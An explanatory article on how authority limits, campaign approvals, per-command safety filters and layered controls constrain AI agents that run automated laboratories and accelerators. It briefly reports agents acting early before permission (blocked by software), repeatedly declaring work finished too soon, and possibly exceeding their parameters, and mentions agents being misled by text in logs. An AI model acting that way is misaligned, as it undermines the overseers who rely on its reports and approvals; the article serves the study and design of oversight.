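# Authority limits for AI agents that run automated laboratories and manufacturing lines

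## What does an AI agent control in an automated laboratory or factory?

In an automated laboratory, programmable machines carry out experimental steps under software control. The equipment ranges from a single robot that dispenses liquids to rooms of linked instruments that run overnight. People traditionally wrote the instructions, but developers are now handing part of that work to AI agents. An AI agent uses a language model to pursue a goal over many steps by calling software tools, including tools that operate equipment. Factories are beginning to try this too. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic opened a trial of its Model Hardware Standard to research laboratories and advanced manufacturers. The standard is a common specification through which agents can operate physical devices.

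Limits on an agent's authority determine which steps it may take alone and which need sign-off, meaning a recorded approval by a named, authorised person before the action takes effect. Approval comes first because commands to equipment use up material, alter samples and can injure people, so a correction afterwards may come too late.

### Scripts, optimisers and agents

Scripted automation repeats a fixed procedure. A person has settled every volume, temperature and movement before the run starts, and the machine does the same thing however the results turn out. Fixed routines can reach enormous scale. The robotic system of the drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* The drawback is rigidity. As Ginkgo Bioworks, in *What is an autonomous lab?*, explains, a change of assay, plate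 layout or container often means re-engineering the system. (Ginkgo sells laboratory robotics and has an interest in the point.)

An optimiser uses the results so far to choose the next experiment. A person gives it a quantity to raise or lower and a search space, meaning the variables it may change and the values each may take. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a review in Royal Society Open Science, trace the approach in reaction chemistry to a system published in 1988, which adjusted the amount of one reagent and the reaction time to increase yield. A much newer system, a mobile robot, ran 688 experiments in eight days in search of better catalysts for making hydrogen, without any model of chemical theory. Neither system could try anything outside its search space. A laboratory in which software chooses experiments this way and automated equipment carries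 them out is called a self-driving laboratory.

An agent turns a goal stated in ordinary language into a plan and commands. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, a scientist and an engineer could spend weeks turning an experimental idea into steps for a robot named Big Kahuna. PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) describes AutoLabs, a group of cooperating agents that translates a written request into those steps. Coscientist, an earlier agent from Carnegie Mellon University, wrote code for a cloud laboratory, an automated laboratory that runs experiments ordered remotely by outside customers.

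A supervisor can read a script before it runs, and can check an optimiser's search space in advance because every experiment will lie inside it. But an agent writes its commands as it works and may write different ones after each result, so somebody has to inspect the commands as they appear or set limits tight enough to make inspection unnecessary.

### The design-make-test-analyse cycle

Experimental chemistry repeats four stages: design (deciding which samples to prepare), make, test (measuring the samples) and analyse (interpreting the measurements). The analysis shapes the next design. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt et al., 2026) reports an experiment at the University of Toronto in which people and an AI agent divided this work to find which oxidant, and how much of it, produces the most of a known organic dye.

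The agent, which ran on the model Claude Opus 5, proposed a design based on the oxidants in stock, and experimental chemists reviewed it. People prepared all 28 samples. Within limits that a researcher had approved, the agent then chose the order in which samples entered an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies the parts by mass, and it requested repeats where a reading looked poor. It could not skip any samples, because the researcher had told it to measure them all. The agent also ranked the oxidants and flagged two samples as probable failed transfers, neither of which ever gave usable data. Three organic chemists checked its identification of the product. The longest stretch without a message from a researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results.

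Liu and colleagues focused on the step from analysis back to design because, they say, it still needs a person in every round. Other laboratories keep people at other points. Google has tested an agent that designs molecules, tries them out on a liquid-handling robot and revises its plan from the results. Staff still review the molecular sequences, check the protocols and supervise the robot, according to *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (Zhang Mengran, 张梦然, 2026), a report in a Chinese science newspaper.

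At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots synthesise new inorganic powders overnight, a jammed rack or a spilled sample halts the work. A graduate student gets an alert, logs in remotely, checks the cameras and tries to fix the fault. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) criticises laboratory designs that assume near-perfect automation, and calls for systems that detect faults and let people step in.

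### Levels of laboratory autonomy

Several scales describe how much of the loop a laboratory runs by itself. The idea comes from cars. *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering*, published in 2020, adapted the driving-automation scale of the engineering body SAE International, with the investigator as the driver and the laboratory as the vehicle. Tobias and Wahab set out five levels:

| Level | What the system does | Examples |
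|---|---|---|
| 1. Assisted operation | Helps with defined tasks | Liquid-handling robots, data-analysis software |
| 2. Partial autonomy | Takes over at least one intellectual task, such as drafting a protocol | Aquarium, a workflow planner |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Runs the experimental cycle and learns from each round; people step in for anomalies | iBioFab, the mobile robot chemist |
| 4. High autonomy | Also revises the hypotheses that a person gave it at the start | Adam, Eve, MicroCycle, A-Lab |
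| 5. Full autonomy | Designs and runs all the research towards a high-level goal that a person sets | None |

In 2025, most self-driving laboratories were rated Level 3 and a few Level 4. The distribution is similar in 2026, with more activity at the higher levels. MicroCycle, at the drug company Novartis, is at Level 4 because it makes, purifies and tests compounds, then chooses which ones to make next.

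Sources disagree about how autonomous the A-Lab is. Tobias and Wahab rate it at Level 4, while *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) rates it at Level 5 and describes its work as wholly independent of human supervision. The lower rating fits better. Scientific American found that people still set the direction of the lab's research and decide what to test next, and the lab's best-known paper needed a correction after outside researchers questioned its claims.

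In a third case, OpenAI partnered with Ginkgo Bioworks, which also runs a cloud laboratory. An OpenAI agent directed several rounds of experiments there, totalling more than 36,000 reactions, and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 per cent against a published benchmark. Level 4 seems right here too, because the agent worked on a problem set in advance.

Alexander Tobias, who co-wrote the 2025 review, told Pharmaceutical Technology in March 2026 that some developers may be getting close to Level 5. Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a roadmap published by Oak Ridge National Laboratory that July, knew of no verified case in which an agent had made a genuinely new discovery and confirmed it by experiment from end to end. The systems that reasoned most independently still relied on people to run the physical experiments.

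Self-driving laboratories are spreading. The Acceleration Consortium's *Impact Report* counts 50 at the University of Toronto alone, and the Canadian firm Telescope Innovations has installed autonomous laboratories for Pfizer and for a Korean drug manufacturers' association.

The same level number means different things on different scales. Tobias and Wahab place the mobile robot chemist at Level 3, while *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* places it at Level 4. In *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, Fox and Martens (2026) define Level 3 as remote operation through a programming interface, with people still in charge of strategy. On Ginkgo's scale, Level 3 means that a scientist can give an agent a finished plan in plain language. The Toronto experiment hardly fits any of these scales, because the agent did the analysis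 and people did the preparation.

An autonomy level also omits much of what a safety officer would ask about. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says that capability, reliability and risk must be reported separately from autonomy. A higher level is not always the goal. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* accepts Level 5 as a goal for a laboratory that owns its equipment, but calls it an unacceptable risk at national facilities, where many research groups share expensive instruments.

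### How a drug production line differs

A research laboratory runs experiments whose outcomes are unknown, while a drug production line is meant to do the same thing every time. The manufacturer develops a process, shows that it works reliably and describes it to the regulator, and staff then follow it as approved. For each batch they keep a batch record, which documents the materials, the equipment, the steps and the people who performed and checked them. The failed sample transfer in Toronto lost one data point, but a drug line's product goes to patients, who cannot tell a good tablet from a bad one.

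Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of rules that medicine manufacturers must follow. In a US drug company, the quality unit is the group legally responsible for approving or rejecting procedures, specifications and batches. In the European Union, a named individual called a Qualified Person certifies each batch before release.

These rules restrict the ability that makes an agent most useful in research. The Google agent's whole purpose is to use the last result to change its next round, but on a production line, a change to an approved process must be assessed and approved before anyone uses it. Early drug research mostly falls outside GMP, so the autonomous laboratories at companies such as Pfizer are not evidence that an agent may run a line that supplies patients.

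### Ability, access and authority

Discussions of autonomous laboratories often fail to distinguish between what an agent is able to do, what its software lets it access and what someone has authorised it to do.

An agent's ability is what it could do with access to every tool. This ability can be uneven. Claude has operated laser systems and laboratory instruments through the Model Hardware Standard, but when protein samples foamed during a trial at the biotechnology company Genentech, researchers had to help it recognize that the resulting errors were physical failures rather than software bugs. Anthropic cites the episode as a reason for continued expert oversight.

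An agent's access to equipment depends on its connections and credentials. The Model Hardware Standard reduces each device to simple operations such as "read" (get the temperature) and "write" (set the temperature). It also generates a file that lists what the agent can measure, what it can adjust and which safety limits apply. An agent with only read access can monitor an oven's temperature but cannot change it, however capable the model is.

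Authority comes from a decision by someone entitled to make it. In Toronto, the agent tried to submit a sample before the researcher had switched on agent execution. It could prepare the request and had a tool for sending it, but the software blocked it. The agent then posted the request in the shared project room for the researcher to review. Liu and colleagues' design matches the agent's access to its authority by letting it propose actions that change something in the laboratory while giving it no direct access to the instrument.

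Many set-ups will be looser. An agent that works under a scientist's login can access whatever the scientist can, including things nobody considered letting it use. A stronger model makes the agent more capable, and a new device driver gives it access to more equipment. Either can be a routine change, made without anyone deciding to give the agent more authority.

### The actions at issue

*Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) proposes that scientists set goals and constraints, agents help to plan and coordinate, instruments report evidence that software can check, and people govern "high-consequence decisions". Most laboratories could accept this division of work, but it is difficult to say which decisions have high consequences.

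An agent has the least control when it only reads data and suggests an interpretation, because a mistake does no physical harm until someone acts on it. Other agents issue commands during an experiment. At the University of Washington, an agent watches a DNA-copying reaction and halts it at the right moment. Agents have more control when they write new protocols or extend the laboratory itself. *Self-Building Labs*, by Bai, Zhao and colleagues, describes a system that develops new robot skills and workflows when an experiment needs them. In a demonstration, researchers set the goals and approved the plans, and the system then took a 96-well synthesis of light-emitting nanocrystals through 19 robotic stages.

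Other powers have effects beyond the experiment. An agent allowed to order materials can spend money and bring new substances into the building. The A-Lab now stops when an ingredient runs out, and an agent that could order more would remove that pause. An agent allowed to raise output decides how much of a product to make, which is a separate power from finding the best way to make it.

AI has already directed work at multiple sites in research. Tobias and Wahab describe a network of at least nine institutions on three continents in which a central AI module planned and scheduled work across five self-driving laboratories. The network found 21 new laser materials. The partners had all agreed to take part, but an outside facility that received a request from an agent would not have agreed in advance.

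Instructing staff is already part of the definition of Level 5. Tobias and Wahab describe the laboratory at this level as "in charge", while the people in it restock supplies, maintain the machines and receive the results.

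## Can a person approve a whole series of experiments at once?

An instrument that needed a person's approval for every command would stand idle overnight, when no one is there to give it. Constant requests can also make approval worthless. Users who must keep confirming trivial actions may get used to confirming everything, according to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave.

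A laboratory can instead approve a campaign, meaning a series of experiments with one objective and one set of limits. A single approval covers every step within those limits. The approver cannot know which steps the agent will take, because the agent chooses each one after the previous result comes in. The approver therefore has to be comfortable with anything the limits allow.

The University of Toronto experiment ran under this kind of approval. In that experiment, an agent measured 28 samples to find the best oxidant for making a dye.

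### What the chemist approves

The researcher describes the campaign and the agent drafts limits for it. In the system that Liu and colleagues built, the draft appears as an approval card in the project's chat room, with buttons to approve or deny it. The samples sit in a plate, a tray of small chambers called wells. The card sets out:

- the objective, here to find the well with the most dye
- the metric, the measured quantity by which the agent compares wells
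- the method, a fixed set of instrument settings
- the injection volume, or how much of a sample goes into the instrument each time
- the budget, or the largest number of injections
- the allowed wells.

Before the approval card appears, the software tests the method against the instrument's requirements. Locking the method protects the equipment and lets chemists compare readings, which they can do only if the same method produced them. If the researcher denies the plan, it stays a draft that the agent can revise and resubmit. If the researcher approves it, the software checks every later request against the approved limits, and nobody has to sign off on individual steps.

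The room also has a separate switch for agent execution. The approval defines what the agent may do in the campaign, but the researcher can use the switch to withdraw permission to act at any time. The withdrawal takes effect the next time the agent tries to change something.

With the switch on, the agent can also register a plate, which means entering the samples in the laboratory's database, and submit single injections. Neither power depends on a campaign, and single injections do not count towards the campaign's budget. In Toronto, the agent submitted 11 single injections before the researcher approved the campaign, and one solvent test also fell outside the campaign. The campaign used 20 injections, so the limit on the card did not cover 12 of the 32. To cap its agent's total use of an instrument, a laboratory would have to count both single injections and those in campaigns.

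Whatever the researcher switches on, the agent cannot approve a campaign, open projects that the researcher has no access to, run a sample that is not in the database, choose a well outside the approved list or exceed the budget. It also cannot take the instrument from another user, delete records or alter the log of its own tool calls. An agent with the switch on can register a plate itself, which weakens the ban on unregistered samples. The ban on altering the log is more important because anyone investigating a mistake will depend on the log.

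### One request, from the agent to the instrument

After finishing with one well, the agent reads the objective, the results so far and the remaining budget, picks another well and submits a request to measure it. Software on the laboratory's server then checks that the emergency stop is off and the campaign is active. It also checks that the well is on the approved list and not already in the queue, that some budget is left and that the method is the approved one.

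Next, the laboratory's database confirms that the sample exists and belongs to a project the researcher may use, and opens a record for the measurement. Finally, a program on the instrument's computer checks that nobody else is using the machine, that the method is on the laboratory's general list and that the 20-run queue has room. If every check passes, the sample goes into the instrument.

When the measurement finishes, a background program copies the result into the project room and wakes the agent with a short message. Conventional analysis software extracts the peaks. The agent interprets them and records its conclusion, then chooses the next well, repeats a poor measurement or ends the campaign. It works from saved records each time, not the earlier conversation, so the campaign can continue after a restart.

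A request that fails a check comes back with an explanation, and the agent has instructions to correct the problem and carry on. No person is involved. The checks compare each request with an existing approval, whereas a stricter design would require a new, single-use authorisation for every command.

### What the checks stopped

In the physical campaign, the agent made 465 tool calls in the main project room, and the software refused or deferred 12 of its requests.

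| Reason | Requests | What the check prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Agent execution switched off | 1 | An injection before the researcher had allowed any |
| Campaign already exists | 2 | A second set of limits on the same experiment |
| Another session using the instrument | 2 | Two users competing for the machine |
| Same call repeated | 3 | A runaway loop of requests |
| Well already in the queue | 3 | Spending budget twice on one well |
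| Queue full | 1 | More runs than the queue can hold |

Nine of the 12 refusals were due to duplicate requests, a busy instrument or a full queue. All 12 came in the first 52 minutes. The next refusal that Liu and colleagues report came after the campaign's last injection. The researcher had asked for the two failed samples to be run again, but the software refused the agent's request because someone was operating the instrument directly.

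The agent never tried to use an unapproved method or exceed its budget, and the software logged no request for a well outside the list. This is a good sign about the agent's behaviour, including during the nearly eight and a half hours when no researcher sent a message. But it also means that the limits the chemist signed on the approval card never had to stop anything, so the campaign tested them less thoroughly than it tested the queue and the switch.

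### How the budget changed the agent's search

The researcher asked for every sample to be measured, so the physical campaign could not show whether the agent makes good choices when it has to leave some out. Liu and colleagues tested this by replacing the instrument with a simulator. When the agent picked a well, the simulator returned that well's stored measurement from the real plate. Everything else, including the checks, stayed the same.

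The 23 replayed campaigns had budgets from 1 to 28 injections. With 1 or 2 injections, the agent never found the best well. With 4, it succeeded in two of three campaigns, and with 8 or more, it succeeded in all 14. It typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, while a random order would take 14.5 on average. With 12 or more injections, it also ranked all six oxidant systems correctly.

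With the largest budget, 28 injections, the agent could test the whole plate. It went through the wells in order and did not reach the best one until its 21st injection. It had instructions to minimise injections, but also to find the best amount of each oxidant, which encourages broad coverage. Liu and colleagues conclude that the budget affects how the agent searches as well as when it must stop, and that an expert should choose it deliberately.

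That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on a single run. Liu and colleagues planned three campaigns at each of nine budgets but, to save money, stopped after one at 20 injections and one at 28. They used one model and one plate. The plate was also an easy test, because the best wells of the next three oxidant systems produced only about 7 to 8 per cent of the winner's signal. They compared the agent with random choice, which is a weak baseline, and not with an ordinary optimiser, which might have done as well.

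### When a limit changes after approval

About 20 minutes after approving the physical campaign, the researcher decided that the agent should measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign. The new number went straight into the campaign record, and nobody repeated the approval step.

The episode caused no harm. The researcher had the authority to approve the campaign, and the agent used exactly 20 injections, so the original limit would have been enough. It would have left no injections for the two failed samples that the researcher later wanted to run again. Liu and colleagues still rightly list the episode as a limitation of their design.

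The software compares each request with the campaign record, but it cannot distinguish a number that a chemist approved from one that somebody entered later. The limit on the agent is therefore only as strong as the control over who may edit the record, which the approval card does not specify. Liu and colleagues state that the agent may not change the limits, but the campaign did not test this. Anyone who checked the card afterwards would see a limit of 20, even though the software would have let the campaign run to 30.

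The task also changed with the edit. When the work was approved, the agent was supposed to decide which wells were worth measuring. After the edit, it had to measure them all and could choose only the order and the repeats. If the replays are a fair guide, changing the number alone can also alter how an agent searches. A higher limit needs the same scrutiny as the original one, and more where the consequences are greater, such as in a factory where the equivalent edit might enlarge a batch of medicine.

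Researchers will often want to change a campaign once it is under way, and here the first need for a change arose within half an hour. Without a formal procedure for amending the approved limits, people are more likely to change them improperly. A suitable procedure would hold new requests while a named person compared the old and new limits, then keep both versions on file. Drug manufacturers already use a procedure of this kind, called change control.

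### Stopping the agent and judging the chemistry

The Toronto system has two stop controls. One cancels whatever the agent is doing. The other, an emergency stop, revokes the agent's permission to act, blocks further requests and keeps it from waking up until a person releases it. Neither interrupts an injection that has already started. That is tolerable for a measurement lasting a few minutes, but it would be a serious gap if the agent were running a reaction that could overheat.

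Nobody used either control during the physical campaign, and Liu and colleagues have not tested a campaign in which a preset warning sign pauses the agent and calls a person. The second gap is more worrying because campaign approval moves people from routine steps to exceptional ones. They can deal with an exception only if something alerts them to it, since a researcher who is asleep for eight hours won't be reading the chat.

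The checks can block a well that is not on the list, but they also cannot detect whether the contents of a listed well are dangerous. In Toronto, people judged the chemical hazard when they reviewed the design and prepared the samples. The agent only sent tiny amounts of finished samples to a measuring instrument, so its worst likely mistake was to waste time on the machine.

Liu and colleagues want to extend the approach to preparation, with the agent choosing the next mixture and a person or robot making it. The approver would then have to consider every combination of chemicals that the limits allow, which is much harder than reading a list of 28 wells. Liu and colleagues suggest that a separate chemical-safety agent could assess the hazards before anyone approves the limits. The Toronto results offer little evidence about how well campaign approval would work for preparation.

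### Routine work or checkable work?

Le Cong, a Stanford University professor and co-founder of LabOS, told the biotechnology magazine GEN that a self-driving laboratory is a bad idea. He thinks people should set the objectives and constraints, govern the risks and interpret the results, while agents carry out routine work and coordinate the instruments. He recommends adding this sentence to an agent's instructions: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval."

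If the instructions don't cover an action, Cong's rule requires the agent to ask, while the campaign approval used in Toronto lets it do anything within the limits, whether or not anyone thought of it beforehand. The Toronto agent chose on its own to repeat several measurements that looked poor, and no protocol listed those repeats in advance. Under a strict reading of Cong's rule, it would have had to ask a chemist about each one. The Toronto agent also interpreted its results as it went along. Cong would leave that job to people because he expects an agent that interprets everything to start making things up.

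Cong's rule is safer when something unforeseen happens, but it depends on the agent obeying it, and Cong himself points out that AI systems sometimes exceed their parameters. Software blocked the Toronto agent when it requested an injection too early, whereas no software enforces a rule that is only written in the agent's instructions.

He also compares laboratory agents to self-driving cars. He says these cars crash 68 per cent less often per mile than human drivers in the same surroundings, so people need only choose the destination. He gives no equivalent figure for laboratories. He thinks the risk of physical harm is fairly low for now because people still have to carry out the physical steps, but he acknowledges that developers are making progress in connecting AI to laboratory equipment.

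The August 2026 roadmap for biology, *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences*, argues for "verifiability-first autonomy" because biological experiments can fail without any outward sign. Contamination, a sample mix-up, gradual drift or an ambiguous instruction can ruin a sound plan. The roadmap would give an agent autonomy only where the instruments produce evidence that software can check, and would still have people verify and interpret the results.

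Other recent work supports this emphasis. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues argue that verifying a candidate discovery is now harder than producing one. Their two-year plan schedules the groundwork for verification in the first year and links between institutions in the second. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, adds that an agent's criticism of its own work is not necessarily an independent check. Adam, an early robot scientist, logged its hypotheses and the origin of its data in a form that others could audit, but newer agents built on language models do not automatically keep such records.

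The Toronto campaign does fairly well by this standard. Each sample contained a known amount of a reference compound, so a missing signal revealed a failed transfer. The researchers remeasured the peaks in the instrument maker's software and got the same best result, and they made a pure sample of the dye to confirm its identity. But they tested each condition in only one well. If someone had added the wrong amount of oxidant by hand, the reference compound would probably have looked normal and the false result would have gone unnoticed.

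Cong's rule and the roadmap's test can conflict. Feeding a cell culture is routine, so under Cong's rule an agent would handle it, but contamination may not show for days, so the task would call for caution under the roadmap's test. An unplanned repeat of a measurement with a clear reference signal is easy to check, yet under Cong's rule it would go to a person.

The roadmap's test is better for choosing which campaigns to approve, because a familiar step can still fail without anyone noticing. Cong's rule is the better default for anything the approver did not foresee. A laboratory could use both, but it would still need someone to assess the hazards, because a dangerous reaction can produce data that can be checked.

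### What model developers say about scope, spending and time

In addition to the limits set by a laboratory's own software, model developers publish rules for how their models should behave when working alone. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec required an agent and its user to share a clear understanding of which sub-goals the agent may pursue, what side effects (including time and money spent) are acceptable, and when the agent must pause for approval.

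OpenAI recommended recording this scope in a form that software can enforce, with fields for the permitted tools, maximum cost and deadline. In one example, an agent booking a business trip proposes a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours before it spends anything. Every scope also had to include a shutdown timer, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. An agent had to ask before going beyond its scope, even if the extra step seemed to be in the user's interest. Any agents it delegated work to had to keep to the same scope, and acquiring resources required explicit authorisation.

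The Toronto approval card has close equivalents for cost and permitted actions, but it has no expiry time. This matters because samples age and instruments drift, so limits that were sensible on Monday may not be by Friday. An expiry time would be easy to add.

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since then, including a reorganisation on 29 October 2026, so a laboratory should check the current text before relying on these details. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. OpenAI had already written in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. Cong would have the agent ask a person about many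 of those details.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the spec's October 2026 edition with an earlier one. He found that the rule on controlling side effects had moved from the highest level of authority, which only OpenAI can set, to a level that users can explicitly override. He regretted the change, though he reports that, according to an AI model he consulted, it made no practical difference. Under other, stricter changes, models should not get around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly, and should support people who try to correct them or shut them down.

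Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes an order of authority in which developers direct an application within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the developer's boundaries. A laboratory that builds its own application can therefore set limits as the developer, and the model should keep to them even if a scientist asks it in the chat to exceed them.

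The new edition also tells models to treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly says otherwise, even when a task looks like a simulation. If models follow this rule, a laboratory can learn more by rehearsing a campaign on a simulated instrument before approving it.

Anthropic's counterpart is the Claude constitution. Mowshowitz says it emphasizes character and virtue, in contrast to OpenAI's principles and rules of action, and thinks the October update may have widened the difference. Good character may make an agent less likely to overspend, but a laboratory still has to set the limit. The Toronto agent ran on one of Anthropic's models, but the researcher set its injection limit.

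## How are an agent's single commands checked before they reach the equipment?

The Toronto agent could choose which sample to measure but could not write its own instructions for the instrument, so a chemist could list almost everything it might do. Other agents write new control code for each experiment, and that code can use any function the equipment offers. Per-command checks, which software or a person applies before a command reaches the equipment, therefore have to cover far more than they did in Toronto.

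One of the most detailed designs protects a quantum physics experiment at Duke University in the United States. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that operates an ion trap, which holds electrically charged atoms and molecules in a vacuum while lasers cool and measure them. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code for five stages of calibration from short requests, such as a request to develop a routine for cooling the ions. Wang and colleagues assume that the agent means no harm but may make mistakes or be misled by text in a log or error message.

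### From script to token

The agent connects only to a program called the safety filter, which stands between it and the equipment. Each script goes through four steps:

1. The agent sends its script to the filter, which scans the code for forbidden instructions.
2. A simulator on a separate computer runs the script, with software models in place of the real devices. It lists every operation the hardware would perform, including each frequency, voltage and pulse, and when each would happen.
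3. The filter compares each operation with limits that the laboratory's operator has set for that device.
4. If every operation is within its limits, the filter issues a token, a digital permit for one call with exactly those contents. Running the call uses up the token, so the agent cannot spend it twice or on something else.

Suppose an operator limits one electrode to between −10 and 10 volts. The agent writes a script that raises the voltage from 2 to 8 volts in one-volt steps. The simulator lists seven settings, all within the limit, and the filter issues a token. The agent then extends the sweep to 12 volts. The first token does not cover the new script, because the script's contents have changed. The simulator now lists 11 settings, and the last two are too high. The filter blocks the whole script, including the nine settings within the limit, so the experiment cannot stop halfway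 through because of a setting that is too high.

The filter uses no language model to decide, so the same script and limits always give the same answer. The agent's code can be as complex as needed because the filter checks what the hardware would do. The filter also approved all 631 realistic calibration scripts in a control set, which matters because staff are likely to switch off a check that keeps blocking ordinary work.

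### Which commands go to a person

| What the filter finds | What happens |
|---|---|
| Every operation is within its limits | The filter issues a token |
| A setting is outside its limits | The filter blocks the script |
| A device or function has no limits on file | The filter blocks the script and refers it to the operator |
| The simulator cannot reach a clear result | The filter blocks the script and refers it to the operator |
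| The action could do irreversible damage | The operator must issue a token |
| The instrument is outside the simulator | The operator must issue a token |

The third row shows refusal by default, which means the filter blocks any call to a device that isn't on its list. If the filter allowed such calls, an operator who forgot to list a device would give the agent unlimited use of it. With refusal by default, the same oversight only causes a delay until the operator adds the device with suitable limits or approves that one call. The operator is still responsible for keeping the list complete and the limits correct, because the filter can't detect a wrong limit.

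An operator's token can allow a set number of repeat runs and lasts until the operator revokes it, so it works like a small campaign approval. The agent needed such tokens when it used a separate signal generator to cancel magnetic noise from the mains supply, because the simulator does not model that instrument.

Wang and colleagues withhold two hazardous devices from the agent. One is a doser that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber. Its valve and high-voltage line belong to the main control system, so they appear in the simulator's list, and the operator has marked them as denied. Any script that uses them fails. The other is the oven that supplies atoms to the trap. It runs from a separate power supply that the simulator does not include, so the filter could not check commands to it, and the agent has no connection to it.

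Leaving a device unconnected is safer where it is practical, because no mistake in a settings file can undo it. Denying commands suits equipment that shares a control system with things the agent needs, and it also leaves a record of any attempt in the log.

### What the simulator cannot show

A script can stay within every limit and still run a pointless experiment. The filter does not catch this, so the agent is supposed to notice poor results and revise its approach. In the magnetic-noise work, it often did not. It repeatedly declared too early that it had finished, and an operator had to point it to a better method.

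The simulator also follows only one path through a script. Some scripts contain a branch, such as an instruction to fire one laser if the detector detects light and another if it does not. The simulated detector always reports no light, so the list shows only the operations that would follow from that reading. Simulating every path soon becomes impractical because ten yes-or-no measurements in a row give 1,024 paths. The filter's guarantee therefore covers only scripts whose hardware operations do not depend on a measurement. The calibration routines at Duke met that condition, but a chemistry robot that adjusts its heating based on a thermometer reading would not.

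A third weakness is that approvals never expire. To save time, the filter stores a record of each script that has passed and issues a new token for an identical copy without simulating it again. If the operator in the invented example lowered the limit from 10 volts to 6, the sweep to 8 volts could still run until the operator cancelled the old approval by hand. Wang and colleagues accept this because simulating every stored script after each change would take too long. A faster remedy would be to label each approval with the version of the limits it passed, and to simulate a script again only if the agent resubmits it under newer limits.

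Wang and colleagues also attacked their own filter on purpose and found gaps, which they plan to close.

No simulator can check that the right bottle is in the right place. In *La Agente Óptima*, Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) connected an agent to a flow-chemistry robot, which pumps reagents through narrow tubes. The connecting software rejects requests that do not fit the robot's current state. It also requires a technician on site to log in and certify the layout of the vials before any chemistry starts. The agent then ran 23 experiments over five days and raised the yield from 30 to 59 per cent, so one physical check at the start did not prevent a long campaign.

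### Layers of protection at a particle accelerator

The Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, California, is a particle accelerator that supplies X-rays and ultraviolet light to more than 40 experimental stations. A bad command could spoil the work at all of them at once. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes the software framework through which an agent helps run the accelerator. The agent writes a complete plan before it acts, and an operator can edit, approve or reject the steps. Every step that controls the machine needs a person's approval.

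In one test, an operator asked the agent to open and close the gaps of certain magnet devices while measuring the beam size. The agent found the right controls among more than 10,000 channels (individual settings and readings), wrote a script and moved the gaps through 30 positions in each direction. It did this without an operator steering it, so the approval evidently covered the whole script, not each movement.

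Hellert (2026), in *Safety Architectures for Agentic AI in High-Stakes Accelerator Control*, divides Osprey's protection into four independent layers:

- The language model writes code in an isolated space and has no direct access to the controls.
- People approve plans, code or individual changes.
- Software checks every change against a list of permitted channels and against limits on its value and rate.
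- Approved scripts run in a restricted environment on a separate part of the network.

The second and third layers make up for each other's weaknesses. A person can see that an experiment makes no sense, which the filter at Duke cannot do. People misread numbers and approve things they should not, but the limits still apply.

Osprey's *Architecture Overview* shows how a single change passes through the checks. An operator asks for half an ampere more current in a magnet that steers the beam. The agent reads the present value, 1.2 amperes, and requests 1.7. The software first confirms that nobody has disabled all changes. It then checks the new value against the channel's minimum and maximum, and the size of the jump against a separate limit, because a sudden move to an acceptable value may still be unacceptable. It asks the operator for approval only after these checks pass, so the operator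 never has to read requests that the software would refuse.

Each laboratory can require a person's approval for every change, skip approval, or let the AI model decide which changes a person should see. The third setting saves time, but it gives the agent some control over its own supervision. If an action needs a person's approval, the laboratory should require it every time.

A second accelerator, the Advanced Photon Source in Illinois, uses Osprey more cautiously. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* that the agents there mostly read data, and that they change settings only within well-defined measurement procedures. Osprey cannot yet settle conflicts between two agents that want to use the same part of the machine, and limits do not help when two commands are each acceptable alone but conflict with each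 other. Du and colleagues recommend a shared lock for each instrument, so that only one program can move it at a time. The lock has to apply to the staff's own programs as well as the agents.

### A formula for the safe operating region

The Duke filter mostly looks at one setting at a time, but danger in a chemistry laboratory often comes from a combination, such as a full vessel, a high temperature and a slow stirrer. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, treats all the limits together. It defines a safe region *S*:

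*S* = { *x* : *h*ⱼ(*x*) ≥ 0 for every *j* }

Here *x* is the state of the laboratory at one moment, including its temperatures, pressures, robot positions and materials. Each function *h*ⱼ gives the margin left under one limit. If a reactor must not exceed 80 °C (another invented figure), the margin is 80 minus the temperature, so at 70 °C it is 10. The laboratory is in the safe region only when no margin is negative.

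A reactor that is just below its temperature limit and still heating up will soon exceed the limit. *Safe-SDL* therefore proposes restricting the laboratory to states from which the control system can keep it within its limits. If the agent sends a command that would take the laboratory out of those states, a controller replaces it with the closest command that would not. Replacing the command suits fast processes, where refusing it and waiting for a better one could do harm. But the laboratory then runs a slightly different experiment from the one the agent requested, and the agent may misread the results unless the software reports the change.

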